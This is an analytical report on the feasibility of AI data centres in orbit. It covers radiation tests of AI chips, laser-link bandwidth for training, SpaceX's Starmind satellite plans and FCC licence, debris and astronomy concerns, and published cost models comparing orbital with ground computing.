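Google tested whether an ordinary chip could survive the radiation in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one of the company's AI chips, called TPUs, in a 67-million-electronvolt proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while it ran memory tests and a language-model workload. They expected a chip in orbit to receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, or 750 rad over a five-year life. The memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, but the other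 tests ran correctly up to 15,000.

This is strong evidence that such a chip can last five years, provided the satellite carries that much shielding. Turyshev gives a rough figure of 5,000 rad over five years in a similar orbit behind only a few millimetres of aluminium. At that rate, it would take about two years for the memory to reach the dose at which Google saw irregularities. Going higher to avoid shadow increases the dose, which Turyshev estimates at 12,000 to 20,000 rad for 1,200 kilometres. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) chooses about 1,600 kilometres to stay out of shadow without taking on more radiation than necessary.

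Google's bit-error results were more mixed. The TPU produced a silent error, a wrong result with no warning, about once every 17 rad. That is about nine a year in orbit, or one in three million queries if the chip answers one per second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this probably acceptable for answering queries but leave open its effect on training. A wrong answer to a query affects one user, but an error in training can spread because training combines the work of many chips. In a training run on 100,000 such chips, a silent error would occur about every 36 seconds.

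Engineers already have partial remedies, because data centres on the ground get silent errors too. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends layers of protection, including memory that corrects its own errors, duplicate runs of the most important calculations, and checks on the output. Operators can also save a training run at regular intervals and go back to the last good copy, though this helps only if they notice the error. Google now has four TPUs in orbit on a test satellite. According to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026), the test will show how the chips perform under real radiation and temperature extremes.

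### Why training is harder than answering queries

A company trains a large model by dividing each batch of text among thousands of chips, which have to average their results before any of them can start the next batch. In a data centre, the chips exchange these results over a dense network of cables. Chips on different satellites have to use laser links, and each satellite can link directly to only a few neighbours.

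Van Berkel, of the Eindhoven University of Technology, compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each group providing about a gigawatt of computing, by how much data per second can cross from one half of the system to the other. The cables linking the racks can carry 28,800 terabytes per second. Satellites linked by lasers like Starlink's, which send 100 gigabits per second, can carry 2.25 terabytes per second in a flat formation and 10 in a cube-shaped one. By van Berkel's formula, training a model with a trillion parameters needs about 4,000 terabytes per second to keep the chips busy, so the satellites would train it roughly 400 to 1,800 times more slowly than the racks. Van Berkel calls the model crude and says only that the cost would rise more than a hundredfold.

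Google proposes flying the satellites very close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a nearby receiver catches far more of its light and can handle much more data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues designed a cluster of 81 satellites within a kilometre of its centre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart and links of about 10 terabits per second. In a laboratory, they reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short distance. They calculated that the satellites could hold formation using only modest amounts of fuel.

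With 10-terabit links, van Berkel's satellites would be only about 4 to 18 times slower than they need to be. Van Berkel assumes a million tokens (pieces of words) per batch, and a batch ten times larger would need a tenth of the bandwidth for the same amount of computing. The cube could then keep up, and the flat formation would reach a little over half speed. Companies can't enlarge batches without limit, because beyond some size the model learns less well. Messages would also still take at least 150 times longer to cross the formation than to cross a data centre. Van Berkel concludes that economical training of the largest models in orbit is not credible within two or three years and looks optimistic even within ten. The short-term conclusion is well supported, but the ten-year one depends heavily on the batch size and on how quickly laser links improve.

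Starcloud, an American start-up, has proposed building one huge satellite, whose parts could be connected by cables instead of lasers. But *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (2026) points out that it would have to be assembled in space, and that such a large structure would be hard to steer and would heat unevenly.

Answering queries avoids most of the problem. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks can serve a trillion-parameter model, and expects that more efficient chips will soon let a single satellite do it alone. For models too large for one satellite, *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) examines ways to divide the work, for example by having one satellite read the user's question and another write the answer.

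A computer in orbit also has to send its answers to the ground. Turyshev is more pessimistic about this than van Berkel, judging interactive services poorly suited to orbit and long training runs better suited, because clouds and the limited time above each ground station reduce the link's average speed. But this limit matters mainly for services that move a lot of data, such as video. Turyshev calculates that a 100-kilowatt satellite with one 200-gigabit laser and four ground stations could exchange 148 gigabytes with Earth for every kilowatt-hour of computing. That is enough for more than 20 billion words, far more than a model could write with that much energy.

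Masayoshi Son's objection about delay is also weak for text. Light travels 600 to 800 kilometres in two to three milliseconds. A user at noon on the equator is a quarter of the way around the world from the nearest dawn-dusk satellite, so relaying the signal would take about 40 milliseconds each way. Few people would notice that delay while waiting for a chatbot.

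## What SpaceX plans to launch and what has flown so far

SpaceX has not yet launched a Starmind satellite. Only other companies' test satellites, carrying a few chips each, have run AI in orbit. SpaceX has a design for the satellite and a factory under construction, and has held a US licence for a million satellites since 25 November 2026.

### AI1, the first satellite

SpaceX showed the design of its AI1 satellite in a video on 8 June 2026, four days before its shares began trading. Quartz (2026) reported that the satellite would be 70 metres (230 feet) across and 20 metres tall with its solar panels unfolded. Its computers would draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Musk compared this with a single GB300 rack, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips rated at 140 kilowatts, according to TechSpot (2026). Each satellite would carry about one of these racks, compared with thousands in a large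 data centre.

The satellites would send their results by laser to SpaceX's Starlink network, which would relay them to the ground. According to *Starmind*, SpaceX's page about the project, AI1 is more streamlined than a Starlink satellite and can take chips from any maker.

In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack. It presented the adapted version, Kyber Galaxy, at a conference in Washington on 1 December. Kyber Galaxy is a third of the size and weight of the rack used on the ground, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). To make it smaller and lighter, Nvidia reworked the cooling, the structure and the electrical parts, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026). Wall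 (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, reported that Nvidia's system could also go into other companies' AI satellites.

The new rack may need more power than SpaceX first planned for. *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, a blog post by the retailer Basenor, reported that Musk had raised AI1's peak power to 250 kilowatts so that it could carry a Rubin rack, but SpaceX's own page still listed 150 kilowatts in August. The figures may change again, since Musk has called the first models a "draft version of Version One", according to BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*. The calculations below use the published average of 120 kilowatts.

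SpaceX also lists AI1's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton. Dividing 120 kilowatts by 70 puts the satellite's weight at about 1.7 tonnes, or 2.1 tonnes if SpaceX used the peak figure. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory study assumed 10 kilograms of radiator for each kilowatt of heat. At that rate, AI1's radiators alone would weigh at least 1.2 tonnes, leaving at most 900 kilograms for the solar panels, battery, chips and everything else. Either SpaceX expects to build much lighter radiators than the study assumed, or its figure, which it calls "vehicle efficiency", leaves out the weight of the computers.

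AI1's dimensions are easier to believe. Scaling down the study's one-megawatt design suggests the satellite would need about 680 square metres of solar panels and 300 square metres of radiators. Both would fit within an outline of 70 by 20 metres.

### The schedule

Musk told Baron that his date for the first launches, the third quarter of 2027, was a guess. Rogers reported that Musk said "We'll start off slow," with significant volume "probably in '28" and very large volume in 2029.

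SpaceX's targets in June were more specific: 1 GW by the end of 2027, then 10 GW and 100 GW. 钛媒体's AI-generated article describes the two later targets as yearly rates and says SpaceX would reach 10 GW in two and a half years and 100 GW in three and a half. That would mean roughly the beginning of 2029 and of 2030.

The 1 GW target looks out of reach on the schedule Musk gave Baron. A gigawatt takes about 8,300 satellites of 120 kilowatts each. If the target is the total in orbit, SpaceX would have at most six months to launch three-quarters as many satellites as the Starlink fleet has. If it is a yearly rate, SpaceX would still have to be launching nearly 700 a month by December 2027. SpaceX could still meet the later targets if the first one slipped, but it would have less time to learn how to build the satellites in volume.

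SpaceX is building a factory for them, called Gigasat, in Bastrop, Texas. It expects the factory to be able to produce thousands of satellites "starting as soon as late 2027". SpaceX has more experience mass-producing satellites than any other company because of Starlink, but AI1 is larger than a Starlink satellite and has far more computing on board.

For the next year or so, nearly all of SpaceX's new computing will be on the ground. The company had 1.4 GW of ground capacity in mid-2026 and expected to pass 2 GW by the end of the year, according to Sataua. On the August earnings call, Musk gave a "tentative target" of 20 GW by the end of 2027 and thought 15 GW was likely even with delays. One gigawatt in orbit by then would equal 5% to 7% of that ground capacity. Building on the ground now is consistent with building in space later. But if SpaceX does add more than 13 GW on the ground in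 a single year, that will weaken Musk's argument, at least for the 2020s, that there isn't enough power on the ground.

### How many satellites and launches

The table shows how many AI1 satellites each amount of computing would take. The weights are based on SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, and the launch counts are based on the assumption that each Starship carries 100 tonnes, roughly what SpaceX designed the current version to lift.

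| Computing | AI1 satellites | Total weight | Starship launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8,300 | 14,000 tonnes | 140 |
| 10 GW | 83,000 | 140,000 tonnes | 1,400 |
| 100 GW | 830,000 | 1.4 million tonnes | 14,000 |
| 120 GW | 1 million | 1.7 million tonnes | 17,000 |
| 200 GW | 1.7 million | 2.9 million tonnes | 29,000 |
| 1 TW | 8.3 million | 14 million tonnes | 140,000 |

If SpaceX based its efficiency figure on peak power, the satellites would be 25% heavier and need 25% more launches. SpaceX would also need more launches if the folded satellites filled the rocket's cargo bay before reaching its weight limit, which is 58 satellites at 1.7 tonnes each.

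At 120 kilowatts each, the million satellites SpaceX is licensed to operate would carry 120 GW, the total that Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) also gives. Adding 200 GW a year, as Musk wants, would therefore take more new satellites every year than SpaceX is allowed to operate in total. Once the network was full, SpaceX could launch only replacements. If each satellite lasts five years, as Baron assumed, that would be 200,000 satellites a year, or 24 GW, about an eighth of Musk's target.

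Larger satellites would solve this part of the problem. If each satellite carried one megawatt, SpaceX would need to launch 200,000 a year to add 200 GW annually. After five years it would have a million in orbit, carrying a terawatt. 钛媒体 attributes that long-term goal to the company, so SpaceX probably has satellites about eight times as powerful as AI1 in mind.

Larger satellites alone would not reduce the number of launches. A satellite with eight times the power needs about eight times the solar panels and radiators, so the total weight per gigawatt stays about the same. To need fewer launches, SpaceX has to get more power from each tonne of satellite or carry more tonnes on each rocket. Doubling both would cut the 29,000 launches to about 7,000.

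At 29,000 launches a year, a Starship would take off every 18 minutes, or about 78 times a day. If each flew once a week, SpaceX would need a fleet of around 550. If SpaceX lost the upper stage on every flight, it would have to build 78 new upper stages a day, which is why Musk's plan depends on reusing them.

### Starship's record

Starship has two stages. The lower stage, the booster, lifts the rocket through the thick part of the atmosphere and turns back. The upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship, carries the cargo to orbit. SpaceX first caught a returning booster with the arms of its launch tower in October 2024, and it flew a used booster in May 2025. The ship is harder to recover because it re-enters the atmosphere at orbital speed and needs a heat shield that survives the heat.

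The third version of the rocket first flew in May 2026, according to KeepTrack's *SpaceX Wins $2.29B Space Force Contract* (2026). Rogers reported that SpaceX had set 13 November, a week after the Baron talk, for its first attempt to catch a ship with the tower. On 3 December, 钛媒体 wrote that SpaceX had still not achieved full reuse. Full reuse requires SpaceX to catch a ship and then launch it again, soon enough for 550 ships to do what would otherwise take thousands.

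The November mission was the 15th Starship flight. The first was in April 2023, so SpaceX has averaged about one every three months. That average is a poor guide to future launch rates, because these were test flights of a changing design. SpaceX's much smaller Falcon 9 flew only twice in its first year but more than 160 times in 2025. If Starship reached that 2025 rate, it could lift a little over 1 GW of AI1 satellites a year. To lift 200 GW a year, it would have to fly almost 180 times as often as the Falcon 9 did in 2025, a rate no rocket has come near.

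Musk told Baron that Starship would cut the cost of reaching orbit "by a factor of 100, or maybe more". That forecast also depends on how often Starship flies, because a reusable rocket is cheap only if it makes frequent flights.

### Terafab

SpaceX would also need far more chips than it can buy. With 72 chips in each satellite, a gigawatt takes 600,000 chips, and 200 GW a year takes 120 million a year. SpaceX and Tesla therefore plan a chip factory in the United States, called Terafab, which Musk discussed in the June video, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026). Notebookcheck describes it as a 2-nanometre plant. "2-nanometre" is the industry's name for its most advanced generation of chips, not the size of any part of them.

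Few companies have ever made chips this advanced, and SpaceX and Tesla are not among them. If Terafab took the five years that Musk says TSMC and Samsung need, it would reach high-volume production in 2031 at the earliest, about two years after he expects very large numbers of satellites. He wants to build faster than the established companies, as he has done with data centres. But building a data centre mostly involves installing machines that someone else has made, whereas making chips requires perfecting hundreds of delicate manufacturing steps.

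Until Terafab produces chips, Starmind has to use the same chips as other companies. Musk said on the August call that SpaceX expected "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's 2027 output, Sataua reported. Each rack SpaceX puts into orbit is one it cannot rent out on the ground, where customers are already paying for racks.

### The chips that have run in orbit

On 2 November 2025, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centres on the ground. It used the chip to run Gemma, a small Google language model, according to SoftwareSeni's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Space-1*. Musk was probably referring to this satellite when he told Baron that one with an Nvidia chip was working fine. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so AI1 would need about 170 times as much power.

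Google's test satellite for Project Suncatcher carries four of the company's TPUs. It launched on 1 October 2026 on a SpaceX rocket shared with other customers' satellites, and on 30 October it sent back its first results from running an AI model, 钛媒体 reported. According to the same article, the chips can work for only about 15 minutes at a time because power and cooling are limited.

A 15-minute run covers about a sixth of an orbit. This limit is specific to this small satellite, and larger panels and radiators would remove it. Chinese engineers have since reported a 45-minute run, also according to 钛媒体. But short runs avoid Starmind's main difficulty, which is getting rid of heat as fast as the chips produce it, all day, for years. A satellite that computes for 15 minutes can warm up and then cool down during the rest of the orbit.

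The two satellites confirm that ordinary AI chips can survive a launch and run real models in orbit. Google's proton-beam test had already suggested that AI chips could withstand the radiation there. Neither satellite has shown that a company can power and cool a full rack. AI1's computers would use about as much electricity as the International Space Station's original solar arrays supply on average, but the satellite weighs around two tonnes, while the station weighs more than 400. SpaceX plans to test a prototype early in 2027, according to 钛媒体, and that will be a much better test of Musk's plan than either satellite now in orbit.

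### The American licence

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies that American satellites use, to approve a network of one million satellites that would serve as orbital data centers. SpaceX called the network a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use all the power of its sun, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites in orbit at the time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026), so SpaceX was asking for about 59 times as many.

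The FCC approved the application on 25 November. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, presented the decision as a matter of national leadership in AI. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) described the approval as starting a competition with China to build computing networks in space.

The approval requires SpaceX to have one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), a summary of the order. If these are all AI1 satellites, the last three targets come to 12, 60 and 120 GW. SpaceX has 14 years to reach a total smaller than what Musk wants to add in a single year. The deadlines are meant to stop companies from holding permission they don't use, and SpaceX may launch faster than they require.

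The altitude limit is a more serious restriction. The licence covers six bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*), but SpaceX had asked for heights of up to 2,000 kilometres. This rules out the dawn-dusk orbits above about 1,400 kilometres that avoid the Earth's shadow all year, so every satellite will need a battery or have to stop computing in the shadow.

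The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for the two bands below 600 kilometres, where the extremely thin air still slows a dead satellite enough to bring it down within years. Higher up, a dead satellite can stay in orbit for decades or centuries. SpaceX must file a final debris plan before launching anything into the other four bands, which start at 686 kilometres. TechSpot gave AI1's planned height as 600 kilometres, so the first satellites could fly in the upper part of the approved range with little change to the design.

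Companies normally have to bring a satellite at these heights back into the atmosphere within five years of the end of its mission. SpaceX wants to move some of its higher satellites into disposal orbits or into orbit around the Sun instead. The FCC put off a decision on this. GeekRadar notes that SpaceX has not yet shown that it can send retired satellites to such orbits.

SpaceX must also report twice a year on how many satellites it has in orbit, how many have come down and how often its operators had to act to avoid a close approach. Outsiders will be able to use these reports to check Musk's forecasts about Starmind.

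### Debris and pollution

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, called the million-satellite plan "a fantasy" in ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). He said that heat is hard to lose in a vacuum, but accepted that many small satellites might manage it at great expense. The radiator calculation for AI1 supports that concession, since about 300 square metres would be enough for its one rack. His objection on heat is therefore mostly about cost.

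His warning about debris is harder to answer. He fears a chain of collisions in which fragments from each crash cause more crashes, in a region that weather and communications satellites also use. SpaceX can steer working satellites around one another, as it does with thousands of Starlink satellites, but it can't steer failed ones. If 1% of a million satellites failed in orbit, 10,000 large objects would be drifting out of control, nearly as many as there are Starlink satellites today. Air drag would remove those below 600 kilometres within years, but not those in the higher bands. The FCC concluded that the network met its debris rules, but it has yet to see the final plan for the higher bands.

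Satellites brought down from orbit burn up and leave metal particles in the upper atmosphere. With a million satellites that each last five years, about 550 would have to come down every day, with a combined weight of about 940 tonnes. The FCC dismissed the environmental objections because it has no authority over such matters, ABC News reported. It did not find them wrong, and nobody has yet shown what so much metal would do. Opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the decision, according to Pultarova (2026), in *Pollution and collision risks*.

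Viasat and Amazon's satellite business, which both compete with SpaceX, asked the FCC to refuse the licence. The other prominent objector was the American Astronomical Society.

### What astronomers would lose

Sunlit satellites leave bright streaks in the long exposures that telescopes use to photograph faint objects. Most satellites in low orbit cause the least trouble in the middle of the night, when they are in the Earth's shadow. Starmind's orbits keep its satellites in sunlight as much as possible to power their solar panels, but the sunlight also makes them visible to telescopes. The American Astronomical Society said in a public statement quoted by ABC News that the satellites would be larger, brighter and visible for longer than existing ones. It also worries that their heat will disturb infrared telescopes, GeekRadar reported.

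In July, the European Southern Observatory estimated that the Very Large Telescope in Chile could lose up to 28% of its field of view to growing satellite networks, according to *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space* (Brogan, 2026). The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which photographs wide areas of sky, could lose most of its images for several hours each night. The satellites would also brighten the whole sky slightly, making faint objects, including asteroids that come close to the Earth, harder to detect even where no satellite leaves a streak.

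In a March filing to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) answered its critics by describing work with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Rubin Observatory on models that predict where its lasers will point, so that it can keep them away from telescopes. It also promised to keep working with radio astronomers to limit interference. These measures deal with the signals that the satellites send, but not the streaks, which come from reflected sunlight. A satellite 70 metres across will always reflect some sunlight. How much depends on surfaces and angles that SpaceX can still change, so the observatory's figures are estimates for satellites that nobody has built.

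### The lenders' condition

Some of SpaceX's lenders may also limit what it can launch. 钛媒体, citing press reports it does not name, says that on 20 November some of the lenders behind about $44 billion of financing for the company asked for a clause forbidding it to launch the AI chips it had pledged as security. The lenders could not repossess chips in orbit if SpaceX failed to repay.

The request was reported second-hand, and SpaceX may not have agreed to it, but the reasoning is sound. A lender can seize a rack in Memphis and sell it to another data centre, but a rack in orbit is useful only to whoever controls the satellite, and it eventually burns up. Even with such a clause, SpaceX could launch chips bought with its own money or with loans secured on something else. 钛媒体 reported that SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public, which is more than enough for the first satellites. SpaceX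 would need lenders to reach hundreds of gigawatts, and they would probably charge more to finance chips they can't repossess.

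## What computing in orbit costs compared with computing on the ground

Several executives who run data centres or rocket companies accept that computing in orbit can work, but expect it to cost more than computing on the ground for at least another ten years. Three published cost models mostly support them. In these models, computing in orbit costs between 1.5 and 4.4 times as much as computing on the ground at 2026 prices.

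### Who expects orbit to stay dearer

Matt Garman is the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing in data centres on the ground. In February 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that space computing "is just not economical" and that there weren't enough rockets to launch a million satellites, Bensinger reported for Reuters. Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* reported that he did expect it to happen eventually. In November he called it "highly unlikely" that orbital data centres would be economical or practical in the next decade or two, mainly because launches are infrequent and expensive, Giella (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Data centers in space*. SpaceX is building Starship to make launches more frequent and less expensive, so Garman's forecast in effect assumes that Starship won't achieve this soon enough.

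Amanda Peterson Corio, head of energy for Google's data centres, gave the highest figure. She told a California conference that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. 金融界 reported a narrower claim, that launching the hardware could cost up to 100 times as much as building on the ground. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned about 6% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, so Corio was casting doubt on one of its investments.

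Other people at Google are more hopeful. Travis Beals, who leads Project Suncatcher, said in October that he didn't expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground within five years, TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reported. But his team has suggested it could be economical by 2035, according to Semafor. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expects people to see space as "a more normal way to build data centers" in a decade or so, Fortune reported.

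Jeff Bezos, who owns the rocket company Blue Origin, disagrees with Musk mainly about timing. He told CNBC that forecasts of two to three years were "probably a little ambitious" and that nobody knew how long it would take, Quartz (2026) reported. He sees cost, not physics, as the remaining obstacle, according to a second Quartz article (2026). The Chinese portal 凤凰网 says he expects computing in orbit to take about 20 years to become cheaper than computing on the ground. Blue Origin has still applied to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites.

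Masayoshi Son doubts that the savings from free sunlight would cover the cost of launching and maintaining the satellites, because he considers electricity a small part of a data centre's running costs, according to 凤凰网, citing Bloomberg. Taken literally, this is wrong, since electricity and cooling make up most of the running costs. But running costs are a small part of the total cost, so his argument still holds.

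### A 16-chip cluster in both places

The most detailed of the three models comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *To Boldly Go*, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) priced the same small cluster on the ground and in orbit. It consists of two servers with 16 Nvidia B300 chips (GPUs), drawing 30.5 kilowatts. They added up the cost of the servers, the cost of whatever houses and powers them, and the running costs. They spread the cost of each purchase, with interest, over its useful life, and divided the total by the hours the GPUs would be available.

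The cluster costs about $4.1 million to set up in orbit and $1.4 million on the ground. That works out to $8.64 per GPU-hour (one chip running for one hour) in orbit and $2.37 on the ground.

The servers cost about $980,000 in either place. Nearly all the difference is between the cost of a building and the cost of a satellite and its launch. The cluster's share of a building with power and cooling costs $382,000. The satellite, without its servers, and the launch cost $3.1 million. The launch accounts for $1.6 million of that, and the other $1.5 million pays for the structure, solar panels, batteries, radiators, shielding, propulsion, assembly and testing.

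Nishball and colleagues put today's Falcon 9 price at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram, so the launch cost implies a weight of about one tonne. At $200 per kilogram, the same launch would cost about $200,000. The last column of the table shows the total at that price.

| Cost per GPU-hour | Ground | Orbit, 2026 | Orbit, launch at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $1.81 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
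| Launch | – | $3.25 | $0.41 |
| Satellite, or building | $0.36 | $3.04 | $3.04 |
| Running costs | $0.21 | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| Total | $2.37 | $8.64 | $5.80 |
| Total with spares and outages | $2.49 | $10.91 | $7.33 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Cutting the launch price by seven-eighths, to $200 per kilogram, would therefore remove less than half of the gap. Computing in orbit would still cost about 2.4 times as much as on the ground, or 2.9 times with spares. Even free launches would only lower the cost in orbit to $5.39. Musk's hundredfold cut would bring the launch price down to about $16 per kilogram, but that would save only 38 cents more than the cut to $200. At that price, most of the remaining gap would come from the cost of the satellite.

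Google engineers say computing in orbit starts to make economic sense when launch prices fall to $200 per kilogram, which they expect to happen in the 2030s, according to 钛媒体. Prices would have to fall by about 20% a year to get from $1,500 to $200 by 2035. At $200, launch costs 41 cents per GPU-hour (see table), less than the 57 cents a ground operator pays for the building, electricity and staff, but an operator in orbit also has to buy the satellite.

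Corio's figure of 100 times might be right for a small experimental satellite, such as Google's own, but it is too high for a fleet. In the table's model, the satellite and launch together cost eight times as much as the building, and the whole cluster costs three times as much as one on the ground. 金融界 cites an Ars Technica analysis that puts the Falcon 9 price much higher, at about $5,000 per kilogram. Even at that price, the launch alone would cost only 13 times as much as the building.

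The same model supports Son's view. Electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to about 18 cents of the $2.37, or 8%. Free sunlight could save at most that much, and in 2026 the cost of controlling a satellite from the ground would cancel that saving. Nishball and colleagues expect the control cost to shrink as operators spread it over larger fleets, bringing orbit's running costs down to 15 cents per GPU-hour by the mid-2030s.

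### Why the models disagree

Two consultancies have also published models. Boston Consulting Group's *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing in orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground. Bain & Company estimates that it costs only about 50% more for a 100-megawatt network of satellites.

Much of the disagreement is about how heavy the satellites are and what a launch costs.

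| Model | Launch price per kg | Weight per kilowatt | Launch cost per kilowatt | Orbit's cost as a multiple of the ground's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues | $1,400–1,800 | 33 kg | $52,000 | 3.6 (4.4 with spares) |
| Elbert and colleagues | $1,500 | 20 kg | $30,000 | 2.5–3 |
| Bain & Company | $600 | 23 kg | $14,000 | 1.5 |

Bain's weight figure comes from its estimate that a gigawatt would need about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches of 23 tonnes each. Its launch price works out to $14 million per flight, which is probably closer to SpaceX's own cost than to what customers pay. Bain also says that launching the system would cost more than the computers, which doesn't fit its own numbers unless the computers cost less than half of what SemiAnalysis assumes. Bain's 50% estimate is the least reliable of the three.

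BCG estimates that a megawatt of computing costs $660 million to $750 million over 20 years in orbit, compared with $230 million to $300 million on the ground. GPUs make up as much as 55% of the orbital total and launches about 22%, according to Computer Weekly's *Cost the major barrier in AI's race to space*, which covered BCG's July white paper. BCG assumes that an operator replaces the chips every five years, which requires four launches in 20 years at $30 million per megawatt each. Adding 30% for failed satellites brings the launch cost to $156 million, or 22% of the total.

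The GPU share is harder to explain. Half of BCG's orbital total is at least $330 million, so the operator in orbit would spend more on GPUs alone than the operator on the ground spends on everything. A 30% failure rate probably explains only part of that. If BCG has overestimated the number or price of the chips an orbital operator would have to buy, its estimate of the orbital premium is too high.

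BCG may also be too pessimistic about cooling. It says a 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 400 square metres of radiator, or one square metre for every 250 watts. A panel at 60 °C that radiates from both faces gives off about five times as much heat per square metre, before subtracting the heat it absorbs. Elbert and colleagues acknowledge that SpaceX's new design has only 110 square metres of radiator, and that cooling may be improving faster than people expected. They still expect the cooling technology to take five to ten years to be fully ready for use.

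Nishball and colleagues warn that cooling in orbit can be expensive, citing the International Space Station. Its radiators cost $340 million to $500 million and remove 70 kilowatts of heat. At that rate, radiators for a 30.5-kilowatt cluster would cost at least $148 million, but in their model the entire satellite costs $1.5 million. Their model is the most expensive of the three, yet it uses radiators about a hundred times cheaper per kilowatt than the station's.

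### Spares, repair and lifetime

On the ground, 3% to 6% of the GPUs in a cluster fail each year in a way that needs a technician. Nobody can send a technician to a satellite, so between 14% and 27% of its chips would have failed after five years. Nishball and colleagues therefore add 20% more GPUs at the start, compared with up to 5% on the ground, and assume that radiation takes the machines offline another 5% of the time. These two assumptions together raise the cost in orbit by 26%. The 20% is reasonable if chips fail no more often in orbit than on the ground, but nobody has yet tested that on a large number of chips.

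BCG considers the loss of whole satellites, because one failed part can make everything on board useless. In its forecast for the next five to ten years, launch prices fall by 67% and satellites become half as heavy. Computing in orbit would then cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground if 30% of satellites fail, and 1.5 times as much if 10% fail. SpaceX can learn how to reduce failures from its thousands of Starlink satellites, though none of them carries a full rack of AI chips.

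SemiAnalysis assumes that a satellite lasts five years and a building on the ground lasts fifteen. The satellite and its launch cost eight times as much as the building, but about 17 times as much per month because the satellite has a shorter life. The building can also house three successive sets of chips, while the satellite's only set burns up with it.

Nishball and colleagues assume that from 2032 satellites will last ten years because robots will be able to work on them in orbit. At today's prices, this would save about $2 per GPU-hour. But Amazon writes off its AI hardware over five years and other companies over as many as six, according to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*. Unless robots could also install new chips, a ten-year satellite would run outdated ones for the second half of its life. BCG rates repair in orbit as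 the least developed of the six technologies it examined, and expects it to take more than ten years.

Investors also want a higher return from a riskier project. SemiAnalysis assumes that capital costs 15% a year for space data centres, compared with 10.3% for those on the ground. The difference accounts for about 80 cents of the $6.27 gap per GPU-hour, and it should disappear if the satellites prove reliable.

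### SpaceX's reply

SpaceX builds its own rockets, so it can launch its satellites for roughly what a flight costs it. If that is about $600 per kilogram, as Bain's figure suggests, the cost in the SemiAnalysis example would fall from $8.64 to $6.61 per GPU-hour. But 钛媒体 reported that SpaceX has stopped taking bookings for shared launches after the end of 2028 because the Falcon 9's schedule is full. While customers are waiting, using a Falcon 9 to launch Starmind satellites costs SpaceX the price a customer would have paid for that rocket. The case for using the lower launch cost is stronger for Starship, provided SpaceX can fly it more often than customers need.

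Starship should cut launch prices a great deal, though perhaps by less than Musk's factor of 100. Nishball and colleagues say SpaceX is aiming for about $250 per kilogram, roughly a sixth of the price they give for a Falcon 9 launch today. Elbert and colleagues expect perhaps $100. These Starship prices all depend on full reuse.

Lighter satellites would help SpaceX more than the last few cuts in launch price. AI1 is listed at 70 kilowatts per ton, more than twice the figure in the SemiAnalysis example. At that ratio, the 16-chip cluster would weigh about 440 kilograms. Andrew McCalip, a space engineer quoted by 钛媒体, says a satellite costs nearly $1,000 per kilogram to build. With launch at $200 per kilogram, the satellite and its launch would cost about $520,000 instead of $3.1 million. The cluster would cost about $3.40 per GPU-hour, or $4.30 with spares, 1.7 times the cost on the ground.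 If AI1's figure is right and includes the weight of the computers, SemiAnalysis's fourfold cost gap is much too large for SpaceX.

SpaceX also argues that customers will pay extra for early capacity because they can't get enough on the ground. Rental prices in 2026 gave this some support. The venture capitalist Tom Tunguz cited an index that showed the hourly rent for Nvidia's B200, a slightly older chip than the B300, rising from $4.40 to $8.08 in six months. But the Chinese outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) reported that by late November, another index, covering five types of GPU, had fallen about 14% in 30 days.

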